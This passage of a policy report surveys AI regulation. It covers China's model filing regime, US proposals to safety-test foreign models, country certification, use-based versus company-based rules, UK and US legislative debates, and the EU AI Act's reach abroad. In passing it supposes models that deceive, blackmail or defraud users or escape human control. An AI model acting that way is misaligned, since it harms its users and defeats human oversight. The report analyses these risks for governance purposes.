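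The system handles many applicants, most of them Chinese companies. The regulator had listed only 64 services by December 2023 and 302 a year later (Cui, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, 2025). The total reached 748 by the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in the previous two months (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). The same notice also counts 955 registrations, a separate procedure that local offices handle for applications that directly call a model someone else has already filed. Every application must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. In Beijing, an average filing now takes two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced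 to 2 months*, 2026).

Foreign services offered in China have to meet the same rules as domestic ones. If a foreign service doesn't comply, the regulator can tell other authorities to take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking it. China can therefore enforce its rules without having to collect a fine from a company in California.

Apple finally received its approval on 15 July 2026. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) lists Apple's service among seven for smartphones, along with Samsung's and those of five Chinese manufacturers. Apple's Chinese version uses technology from Alibaba and Baidu, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*, so the approval did not bring an American model into China. Several of Samsung's flagship phones will also carry a Chinese model, made by ModelBest,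 according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Both companies are keeping two versions, as in the table's second row. China's rules determined what Apple could sell to Chinese customers, but there is no sign that they changed how anyone trains models in the United States.

In April 2026 the regulator and four other departments added to the 2023 rules with separate measures for AI that imitates human personality, such as companion chatbots. Providers must manage security from deployment to the end of the service and may not give users' conversations to third parties (GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026)). The measures came into force in July. That month's bulletin from Merits & Tree also reports that China's economic planning agency wants to speed up work on a general AI law, and that the first phase of an enforcement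 campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is more than ten times the number of filed services, so even a government with China's control over its internet cannot rely on checks at entry alone.

### Safety tests for every model

American politicians and officials began to discuss ways to restrict Chinese models after Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable American models, and Moonshot published its weights eleven days later. US officials also accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, which Moonshot denies.

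Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that all sufficiently capable models, American or Chinese, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before entering the American market. The tests would check whether a model could assist cyberattacks, help someone make biological weapons or escape human control. Testing would continue after release, and the authorities could withdraw a model if they found a flaw that the first tests had missed. The tester might be a government body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation with a network of approved auditors, or an industry organisation supervised by the government, like the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

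The article defends the proposal partly by saying that China screens all AI models before deployment. That overstates the Chinese rules, which cover services for the public and concentrate on political content. The rules are still a useful precedent, because China makes American companies submit their products for inspection and is therefore in a weak position to complain when the United States inspects Chinese ones.

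Open-weight models are in one way the easiest to test, because the agency can download the weights and examine them for as long as it likes without the developer's help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has already published a preliminary analysis of Kimi K3. For a foreign hosted model, the agency would depend on the access the company gave it.

Timing is a harder problem because no American agency can make a company in Beijing wait for test results before it publishes weights. If Kimi K3 later failed the test, the government could order American cloud companies to stop offering it and businesses to stop building on it, but thousands of people might already have copies. The test would therefore limit commercial use more than possession of the model.

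The choice of tests matters too. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the security firm CrowdStrike gave programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model. When the prompts included subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, the model was up to 50% more likely to produce code with severe security flaws. Tests limited to catastrophic risks could easily miss a fault like that. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* says its tests should reduce the risk to "a manageable level", but this can't be confirmed because figures on catastrophic risk are lacking.

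### Certifying countries instead of companies

A market country can test a finished model, but it can't inspect a foreign data centre or check whether the developer protected the weights during training. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes leaving those checks to the developer's own government and using trade to make sure it does them.

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that had written them into law and could enforce them. They suggest that each country license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. Their example threshold for models is 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's. Each government would supervise its own companies, so the companies would not have to show technical secrets to foreign inspectors. A country without enough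 experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

Participating countries would ban imports of AI from uncertified countries and of goods whose supply chains use that AI. They could also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues consider making such bans a condition of certification. Normally, a government that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade while other governments share the benefit, so each has a reason to leave punishment to the others. Under this condition, a government that stopped enforcing the bans would risk its own certification.

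The plan combines development rules at home with a market-access rule at the border. Suppose country A has no licensing system and country B is certified. B would refuse all of A's models, even safe ones. It might also refuse cars from country C if the manufacturer had used one of A's models to design the brakes.

Trager and colleagues draw on three existing systems. One is aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The United States can bar all of a country's airlines if that country's supervision falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the EU have related policies. Accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better engines, radar and weather forecasts must account for a good deal of this. Trager and colleagues themselves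 credit a wide network of regulators, airlines and airports for much of the improvement.

In shipping, the International Maritime Organization audits governments but cannot punish them. Ports penalize countries that fall short by detaining their ships or turning them away. Trager and colleagues say that requiring countries to write enforcement into their own laws has worked well in parts of this system, although they give no figures for its effect on safety.

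The Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' laws against money laundering and lists countries with weak controls. By its own count, 76 per cent of countries complied with its 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. This is good evidence that governments will change their laws to stay off the list, but not that criminals launder less money, which Trager and colleagues accept is inherently hard to measure.

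Market entry is easier to control in aviation and shipping than in AI, because aircraft have to land and ships have to dock where an official can check their papers and stop them. Nobody can tell from a car's brakes which AI model helped to design them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They mention chain-of-custody audits, which the timber industry uses to trace wood from forest to shop because certified and uncertified planks look alike. Similar audits could work for a model that a company openly builds into a product, but they would be much less reliable for one that a supplier's engineer used briefly.

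Politics is a further difficulty, because the major powers' interests diverge on AI, whereas they broadly agree that aircraft shouldn't crash. Trager and colleagues worry that governments would use inspections to learn rivals' secrets. They also warn that if a few large markets left, others might follow. Most notable models come from the United States and China, so members of a system that excluded either country would have to give up many of the best models and the goods made with them. A ban on AI from uncertified countries makes more sense for bringing in the last few reluctant governments than for persuading the United States or China to join.

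### Small markets

Most countries are in the third row of the table. Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that middle powers (countries with sizeable economies but no leading AI developers) will need foreign models to keep their companies competitive and defend against AI-assisted attacks. They mostly get these models through open-weight releases, consumer subscriptions and APIs, on terms they usually can't enforce. If such a country threatens to shut a developer out, it may harm itself more than it harms the developer.

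Small countries can improve their position by acting together. If ten of them, each worth $15 million a year in profit, adopted the same test and accepted a single result, the developer would weigh a $40 million compliance cost against $150 million in annual profit, as in the first row of the table. Leicht also recommends joint negotiations, although he aims to secure supply rather than impose conditions.

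A small country can also copy the rules of a larger one. Once the developer has complied for the larger market, showing the small country the same documents might cost $3 million, which leaves $12 million of the $15 million profit. This gives the small country a reason to adopt EU-style requirements even if it would have written them differently, but it gains little power to ask for anything new. Brazil could probably obtain a test report the developer had already written for the EU, but might struggle to get a separate one on how the model performs in Portuguese.

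### Protectionism and trade law

A safety test can be used to keep out competitors. In the American debate, Just Security warns that treating Chinese open models as too risky and American ones as safe would use safety as "a smokescreen for protectionism". CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* says the White House's reported proposal for a ban is meant to protect American firms. Leicht argues that middle powers may also be tempted to burden foreign AI with regulation to create demand for a weaker national champion. China's system does not formally reserve the market for Chinese models, but it may already have kept out foreign competitors. Apple, for example, turned to two Chinese suppliers.

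The obvious safeguard is to apply the same published tests to domestic models. This helps, but identical rules can still favour one side. If American companies mostly sell hosted models and Chinese companies mostly publish weights, a requirement that developers be able to switch a model off would exclude far more Chinese models than American ones. The requirement might still be reasonable. Just Security suggests that a neutral international agency could do the testing, with results that every government would accept. That would make it harder to skew a test in favour of local companies, provided governments could agree on who runs the agency.

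Trade agreements limit what governments can do, though probably less than opponents of market-access rules suggest. Whether these agreements apply to AI is debatable. Even if they do, the main treaties on goods and services let governments restrict trade where necessary to protect life or health, so long as the measure isn't arbitrary discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. They also contain broad exceptions for essential security interests. The agreement on technical barriers to trade allows safety requirements and favours those that follow international standards.

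Trager and colleagues set out the "necessity test" that a trade restriction may have to pass at the World Trade Organization. Judges weigh the importance of the interest at stake, how much the restriction helps protect that interest, and how severely it limits trade. They also ask whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think import controls would probably pass if they reduced the risks effectively and followed agreed international standards.

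That seems right for Just Security's proposal. Few interests are more important than preventing epidemics, and testing each model excludes only those that fail. Certifying countries is harder to defend because it would shut out a careful developer whose government had no licensing system. The developer could argue that B should test its model instead. B's best response would be that testing the finished model cannot show whether the weights were secure during training. That would be a stronger reason to exclude the model than to exclude a car designed with its help.

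### The model that stays abroad

If B bans the sale of a foreign model, the developer can still sell it in A, where somebody could use it to start an epidemic that reaches B or to attack B's banks.

Supporters of market-access rules can reply that losing B's customers costs the developer money, and most companies would rather fix a model than lose a large market. In the table's first row, complying worldwide is worth $100 million a year more than withdrawing, and people in A get the safer model too. This pressure works when the market is large and the fix drives away few customers elsewhere. It fails if the developer can satisfy B with a filter that it leaves off for everyone else. To protect its residents from a pathogen made abroad, B would have to require a change to the model sold in every country, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data. B would also need enough customers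 to make the developer accept that requirement.

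## The case for regulating uses or companies instead

Training licences and market-access rules both require developers to satisfy officials about their models. Some critics think governments should punish people who use models to do harm, rather than regulate the models themselves. Others would regulate the few largest AI developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks, whatever models those developers build.

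### Hammers, fraud and existing law

a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, an article from a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, compares AI to a hammer. Courts punish someone who attacks a person with a hammer, but lawmakers don't write special rules for making hammers. In the same way, someone who commits fraud with AI is guilty of fraud. The article adds that rules on how engineers build models would burden small developers without making the fraudster any more liable.

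Whether a model does harm also depends on where people use it. A summary that leaves out a detail is a nuisance in a sports report but dangerous in a patient's notes. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that a regulator who certifies a model before release cannot foresee all of its future tasks, tools and settings, since some of the tools don't exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use and compares this to how governments regulate driving and medicine.

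The case for regulating uses is stronger once a developer has published a model's weights. Rules that bind the developer can't stop a stranger from running the model, but the police can still arrest the stranger for using it to commit a crime. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never cause harm. It warns that a government seeking this guarantee for AI would have to keep people away from the models themselves and let them use only a tightly controlled service like ChatGPT. Only the companies that run such services would then have full access.

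Thierer, who objects to the surveillance that training licences would need, also expects the licences to stifle innovation, according to the R Street Institute. The institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports the Trump administration's advice that Congress create no new AI regulator and rely on agencies that already know their sectors.

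The hammer comparison works well for fraud. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who disagree with the use-only position, accept that the law already forbids many predictable abuses of AI, such as stealing someone's identity or sharing sexual images of children. But governments also regulate how companies make some tools. Ritchie points out that the law covers both how people drive and whether cars have seatbelts.

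### Faults that users cannot fix

Suppose a school buys a tutoring app, and the model behind it starts sexual conversations with pupils. The school can stop using the app, and the firm that made it can add a filter. Neither can retrain the model, and every other school using an app built on that model has the same problem. Ritchie lists this kind of behaviour among the harms that only developers can properly prevent, along with models that make it easier to hack a bank and models that escape human control.

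Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the user may be the victim. If a model learned during training to deceive people, it might blackmail or defraud its user, who would have had little chance of noticing the fault before it did. A law that regulates the user's conduct would not protect them from this.

Another weakness is that liability comes only after the harm and can't undo an epidemic. The threat of a lawsuit may still make a developer more careful if victims can trace the harm to the model and the developer can afford to pay. A use-only policy weakens that incentive if it also protects developers from liability for what their customers do.

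Rules on use can also be burdensome. HB 1709, the abandoned Texas bill on AI in decisions about jobs, banking and similar matters, defined a "decision" to include any step with a material effect on someone's access to them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed an impact assessment and a risk management plan just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Using a chatbot to draft the job description might have triggered the same requirements. Judges could have read the bill more sensibly, and a narrower law could avoid the problem. Still, many businesses covered by such laws can't answer technical questions about a model they didn't build.

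### Britain's argument with itself

Britain mainly regulates how AI is used. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, whom Ritchie quotes, describes the policy as regulation "at the point of use by regulators who understand their sectors". Britain has no general AI statute. Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) explains that the government relies on laws and regulators for data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety.

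The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Ritchie wants the government to keep that promise by enforcing commitments that most of these companies have already made. Under the voluntary Seoul principles, they agreed to identify and manage risks, including by testing models before deployment, and to tell governments how they had done so. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models, but it can't make a company provide a model or fix a fault.

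Pressure for such duties grew in the autumn of 2026. Members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). In September, a government spokesperson said that ministers should not assume existing rules would always be enough. A few weeks later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far new rules should go.

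On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed regulations and consultation to follow. Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the amendment as far too broad. She writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and impose sanctions if they refused. On her reading, the law could impose these duties on a developer because an essential service, such as an energy company or data centre, used its model.

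A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Among other things, the government has no legal power to obtain models for testing or to halt deployment. It also lacks independent checks on companies' safety claims, controls on training and internal deployment, and compulsory incident reports. The committee thinks Britain may need several remedies at once, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and criminal penalties for people who misuse models. It also acknowledges that most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

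Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing on 6 December. He feared that Britain would lose access to the best models and said no single country could pass such a law (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Officials also worry that a new regulator could make AISI lose its early access to American models. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) also describes Reynolds as objecting to Britain acting alone. His case rests on Britain's weak bargaining position, so he could accept every point about faults that users can't fix and still oppose compulsory testing.

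There is some evidence on how much strict AI laws reduce access to models. Elle Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no AI statute, so an AI law can't explain its 7%, and the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher despite the AI Act. This makes a general withdrawal from Britain look unlikely if it passed its own law, particularly one that required only tests companies had already promised to carry out. But a British law could reduce access more than the EU comparison suggests, because Britain is a smaller market, and the percentages don't show how important the missing models were.

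Ritchie also doubts that access is worth as much as its defenders believe. They argue that if someone abroad used AI to create a virus, Britain would want a model that could find a cure. He replies that making a deadly virus is much easier than stopping one, so having the same model might not help much. He accepts that a British ban couldn't keep out a virus made elsewhere, but a ban could keep a model that has sexual conversations with children off the British market.

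### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus regulation on large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Their sample statute would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. A start-up that spends $50 million would be exempt regardless of how much training compute its model used.

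They prefer spending to training compute partly because compute has become a poor guide to ability. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many larger ones at programming and almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Such models also do better with more computing power to work on an answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. Officials would also have to decide whether to count computing power used to create artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run. A company's annual spending changes more slowly than its technology, and legislators can follow it more easily.

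The more important argument for regulating companies is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal the design of a new training method, hire a saboteur without proper checks, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such mistakes. It might also own one model that is a skilled autonomous agent but can't provide dangerous biological information, and a weaker model that can. Testing each model alone could miss what the two could do together. Rules for users wouldn't help with any of this, since it can all happen before the developer has a customer.

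Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks and insurers, which American law regulates largely as companies, with different duties depending on features such as size. A bank's product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal controls fail, whereas a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after selling it. A widely used AI service is more like the bank's product, because the developer keeps changing it and attackers keep looking for new ways to manipulate it. The comparison fits hosted models better than open-weight ones, because better management can't fix a model once the company has published its weights, though it can prevent later bad releases.

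The paper doesn't say how strict the duties should be. At a minimum, developers might have to regularly disclose any dangerous new abilities they have found, how they tested for them, and how they monitor internal deployment. A stricter law could require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or outside auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. Regular disclosures have a practical advantage over reports on each new model, because nobody has to decide how much a model must change to count as new.

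The biggest weakness of regulating only the largest companies is that a smaller one might build something dangerous. If many developers below the threshold could make models that help produce biological weapons, the law would miss most of the danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this, beyond making essential infrastructure much harder to attack. Advanced open-weight models are only months behind the leading models, so governments can't treat this as a distant problem.

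In July 2026, a bipartisan group of six US House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, which adopts part of this approach. The bill sets out three tiers of developer, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It measures revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties, added to those of lower tiers |
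|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially modified model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a government-licensed body to assess whether its precautions are adequate |

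The bill's spending threshold applies only to companies that have trained a large model, so the bill keeps the compute threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise. They describe combining the two kinds of threshold as a possible intermediate step. The bill's spending threshold for a large developer is also lower than theirs, at $1 billion over three years, or about $333 million a year on average. Developers wouldn't need permission to train or release a model, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding.

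### A large developer with no local office

Suppose a company in Beijing spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI and has no staff, offices or assets in the United States. Its spending is well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold, and their sample wording has no territorial limit. But American officials can't inspect its security, interview its engineers or question its chief risk officer. If it doesn't publish accounts, they may not know how much it spends.

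The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would cover some foreign developers, but its wording leaves room for argument. A frontier developer must operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", which normally means trade between American states or with other countries. If the Beijing company sells access to Americans, it probably qualifies. The same phrase also limits which spending counts. The company could argue that the salaries it pays Chinese engineers in Beijing aren't part of America's foreign commerce. If a court agreed, and only $200 million spent on American cloud services counted, the company would have to publish reports on its models but wouldn't need an audited safety framework.

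Even if a court counted all the spending, the United States could mainly threaten to shut the company out of the American market, which would make the company rule a market-access rule. The United States could then demand reports from an independent auditor in China, but it would have to trust the auditor. The duties that most distinguish this approach, such as protecting trade secrets and supervising staff, are especially hard to check from abroad. Company-based regulation is therefore much more useful to the United States and China than to most other countries. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

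### Washington and the states

In the United States, the line between development and use also affects which level of government may act. Congress can override state laws on interstate commerce. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, President Trump ordered officials in December 2025 to prepare a proposal for a single national policy on AI. Government Technology's *What the New Federal AI Framework Could Mean for States* reports that some experts consider the order illegal.

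The White House published its proposed national AI framework on 20 March 2026. The proposal didn't change the law, because only Congress can enact it (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). It would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House calls "inherently interstate" (The Slop, *White House Wants One AI Rulebook. States Weren't Asked*). States could still enforce general laws against developers and users, decide where companies may build data centres, and set rules for their own use of AI (Consumer Finance Monitor, *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

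The proposal would also restrict some state rules on how AI is used. PBS's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* reports that states could not "unduly burden" the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without it, or penalise developers for other people's crimes. A state could still punish an employer for discrimination, but it might not be able to require an assessment of the hiring software first.

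The interstate commerce argument against state AI laws is strongest for rules on training. A company in San Francisco usually trains one model for the whole country. If New York required it to remove certain material from the training data and Texas required it to keep that material, no single model could satisfy both. If only New York had a rule, people in Texas would probably get a model shaped by legislators they hadn't elected. A New York law on the use of AI in hiring, by contrast, mainly affects employers who recruit there.

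Opponents of preemption can reply that courts already deal with state laws that go too far. Under the *Pike* test, a court strikes down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is excessive compared with its local benefits. An essay in Just Security warns that the phrase "undue burden" comes from this doctrine and has no settled meaning in preemption law. It urges policymakers to examine the wording closely before enacting it, so that judges don't have to work out what it means. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, argues that states have protected people while Congress has stalled.

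States may be regulating AI development less than the debate suggests. *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of state AI bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, finds that most don't regulate how companies build AI systems. This weakens the case for urgent preemption. It also means Congress could override state development rules and leave most state activity on AI alone.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on developing models for three years but left laws on use and deployment in place. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The draft met opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's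 *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that deploy AI and people who use it, protect children, and decide what AI their own agencies buy. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal duties. The sponsors want one national standard instead of what one of them calls a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

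Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, has been pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Until Congress passes one of these bills, developers must follow the state laws.

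Under these proposals, states would give up power on very different terms. The FRONTIER Act would replace state safety rules with similar federal ones and add a power to stop a dangerous model. The White House proposal would end state control over development but, as PBS notes, doesn't address catastrophic risks such as AI agents that escape control. If Congress adopted only that proposal, New York could still punish a bank that used AI to discriminate against borrowers, but it couldn't require a California developer to protect its model weights from theft. No federal safety law would replace New York's.

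## How far the EU AI Act reaches developers abroad

The EU AI Act is a single AI law for all 27 member states, whereas Congress has so far failed to pass one for the whole US market. The Act also covers companies that have no office in the EU, which makes it the best available test of how much a market country can demand from developers abroad. Its wording is very broad, but there is much less evidence of how far the EU can enforce it against those developers.

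### Three routes into the Act

Article 2(1) lists who must follow the Act. Points (a), (b) and (c) matter most for foreign companies, and they depend on the difference between an AI model and an AI system. The model is the trained component. The system is the finished tool that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, and it often combines a model with an interface and other software.

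Point (a) covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers that put a system into service in the EU, for example by supplying it directly to its first user. A company in San Francisco that sells a bank in Madrid access to its model through an API is a provider under point (a), even if all its staff and servers are in California. According to Recital 21, included in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *Article 2 Scope*, the Act treats European and foreign providers of AI systems alike to create a level playing field and protect people's rights throughout the EU.

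Point (b) covers AI deployers that are established or located in the EU, so it applies to a foreign company only if the company has some presence there. If a Japanese carmaker uses AI software to rank job applicants at its factory in Poland, it has to follow the Act's rules for deployers there. Point (b) puts no duties on the company that made the software, which the Act can reach only through point (a) or point (c).

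Point (c), the most ambitious of the three, covers providers and deployers outside the EU if someone uses the output of their AI system inside it, even if the system itself runs elsewhere. Suppose a company runs a program at its Toronto headquarters to rank applicants for a job in Lyon. The company is a deployer, the program's maker is a provider, and point (c) can apply to both, although the Act's detailed duties for hiring software don't start until December 2027.

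Lawmakers added this rule to stop companies from avoiding the Act by sending work abroad. Recital 22 describes a European company that hires a foreign contractor for a task involving a high-risk AI system. A Dutch insurer, for example, might send customers' files to a contractor in India, which scores them with its own software and sends back the results. Without point (c), the insurer could use scores from a system that didn't meet the Act's requirements, because nobody had sold or run the system in Europe.

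Point (c) does not mention general-purpose AI models, as the legal researcher Bartylla notes in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*. If a New York agency uses an American model to write an advertisement that runs in Berlin, that use does not subject the model's developer to the EU's rules on models. But many developers also make systems, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, and point (c) might still apply to them as system providers. They would then have to follow the rules for systems, such as the bans on certain practices, but would not have to document or test the underlying model.

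This omission matters because the Act's main rules on catastrophic risk apply to models. A developer that keeps its model off the EU market avoids those rules, even if Europeans read a lot of the model's output.

### The logo that ended up in France

The output rule can catch companies that never meant to do business in Europe. *The EU AI Act's extraterritorial scope*, by the lawyers Hickman and Harper, gives the example of a British design company that uses an AI image generator to make a logo for a customer in Morocco. If the customer later opens an office in France and uses the logo there, point (c), read literally, applies to the British company. Even a contract forbidding the customer to use the logo in the EU would not help, because the rule depends on what the customer does. Hickman and Harper conclude that every organisation in the world that provides or professionally uses AI systems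 risks falling under the Act, often for reasons it can't control.

That reading is fair, but it overstates the practical risk. A company covered by the Act has only the duties that apply to its particular system and use. Making an ordinary logo is neither high-risk nor banned, so the British company would have to do little more than support its employees' understanding of AI. Since 2026 the Act has stated that this doesn't mean guaranteeing any particular level of knowledge. The output rule is a much bigger problem for a foreign company whose software ranks job applicants or does something the EU prohibits.

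Recital 22 is also narrower than point (c). It refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", whereas point (c) doesn't mention intention. According to Bartylla, the European Parliament had put this condition in one of the Act's operative provisions, and negotiators moved it to the recital. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law but don't let them override its articles. Hickman and Harper compared the two passages in 2024 and could not tell whether intention would matter.

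Bartylla suggests several ways to limit the rule. If a system controls something physical, its output would count as used where that thing is, so software that cools a server farm in Morocco would fall outside the Act even if Europeans depend on the servers. If another EU law already covers the activity and addresses similar risks, that law's territorial limits would apply. An American dating app that sorts its users with a prohibited biometric system would then come under the Act if it targeted people in the EU. In the few remaining cases, whether the Act applies would depend on where the affected person is.

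He would also excuse a provider that had done everything reasonable to keep its system's output out of the EU, because otherwise it would be held responsible for its customers' choices. He thinks a deployer should meet the intention requirement if it knows the output is being used in Europe. The British designer didn't know about the French office, so on this view it would probably be outside the Act. These limits are sensible, but they are one scholar's proposals, and no company can safely rely on them until a court or the Commission adopts them.

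Some limits are firmer because they are in Article 2 itself. The output rule doesn't apply if people in the EU use the output only for military, defence or national security purposes. Foreign police forces that share information with European ones under an international agreement are exempt if their country adequately protects people's rights. Private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes are also exempt.

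### Compared with the GDPR

By contrast, Article 3 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, covers companies established in the EU and foreign companies that process personal data to offer goods or services to people in the EU or to monitor their behaviour there. Hickman and Harper describe the rule for foreign companies as a test of whether a company has aimed its activities at Europe, at least in part. A website does not meet this test just because Europeans can open it.

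Suppose a clinic in Buenos Aires uses diagnostic software on a local patient, who later emails the report to a doctor in Rome. The GDPR doesn't apply to the clinic, which offered nothing to anyone in the EU and monitored nobody there. The AI Act's output rule might apply, because the doctor is using the report in Rome.

For general-purpose models, however, the AI Act reaches less far than the GDPR. The GDPR covers a foreign company that monitors Europeans even if it sells nothing in Europe, but the AI Act imposes duties on a model developer only if it has put its model on the EU market or plans to.

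The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, changed none of this. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, rewrote two paragraphs of Article 2, on product safety laws and on data protection, and added a new one on overlaps with other product rules. It did not change Article 2(1), as shown in the amended version in *Article 2 Scope*, or the duties of model providers and the Commission's powers to enforce them.

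### When a model is on the EU market

Whether the Act applies to a model developer abroad therefore depends almost entirely on point (a). The Act defines placing on the market as first making a model available in the EU, and making available as supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not the supplier charges for it. Recital 97 mentions software libraries, APIs, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of doing this. The European Commission adds cloud services, integration into apps, and some of a company's internal uses that affect people in the EU.

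Publishing weights free of charge does not by itself exempt a developer from the Act. A start-up that gives its model away to attract paying customers is probably acting commercially, while a student who posts a small model as a hobby probably isn't.

The main guidance is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so developers have good reason to follow them.

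### If the developer stays out and its customer does not

Suppose a company in Singapore trains a large language model and doesn't want to deal with EU law. Its licence clearly forbids distributing or using the model in the EU, or building it into products for the EU market. A software firm in Turkey ignores the licence, builds the model into a translation app and sells the app in Germany.

Under the Commission's guidelines, the model is now on the EU market, and the Turkish firm is its provider, although it neither trained nor modified the model. The Singaporean company has no duties under the Act because its licence excluded the EU. Without that exclusion, it would have been the provider, even though it supplied the model only to a firm in Turkey.

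The exclusion rule is fair to the developer, but it leaves the Turkish firm with duties it can hardly meet. The firm has to document how the model was trained and publish a summary of the training content, and only the company in Singapore has the information to do either. That company has no duty to help and might prefer to sue the firm for breaking the licence. If the model is among the most advanced, the firm must also assess its risks and protect it from theft, although the firm doesn't control the original copy of the weights.

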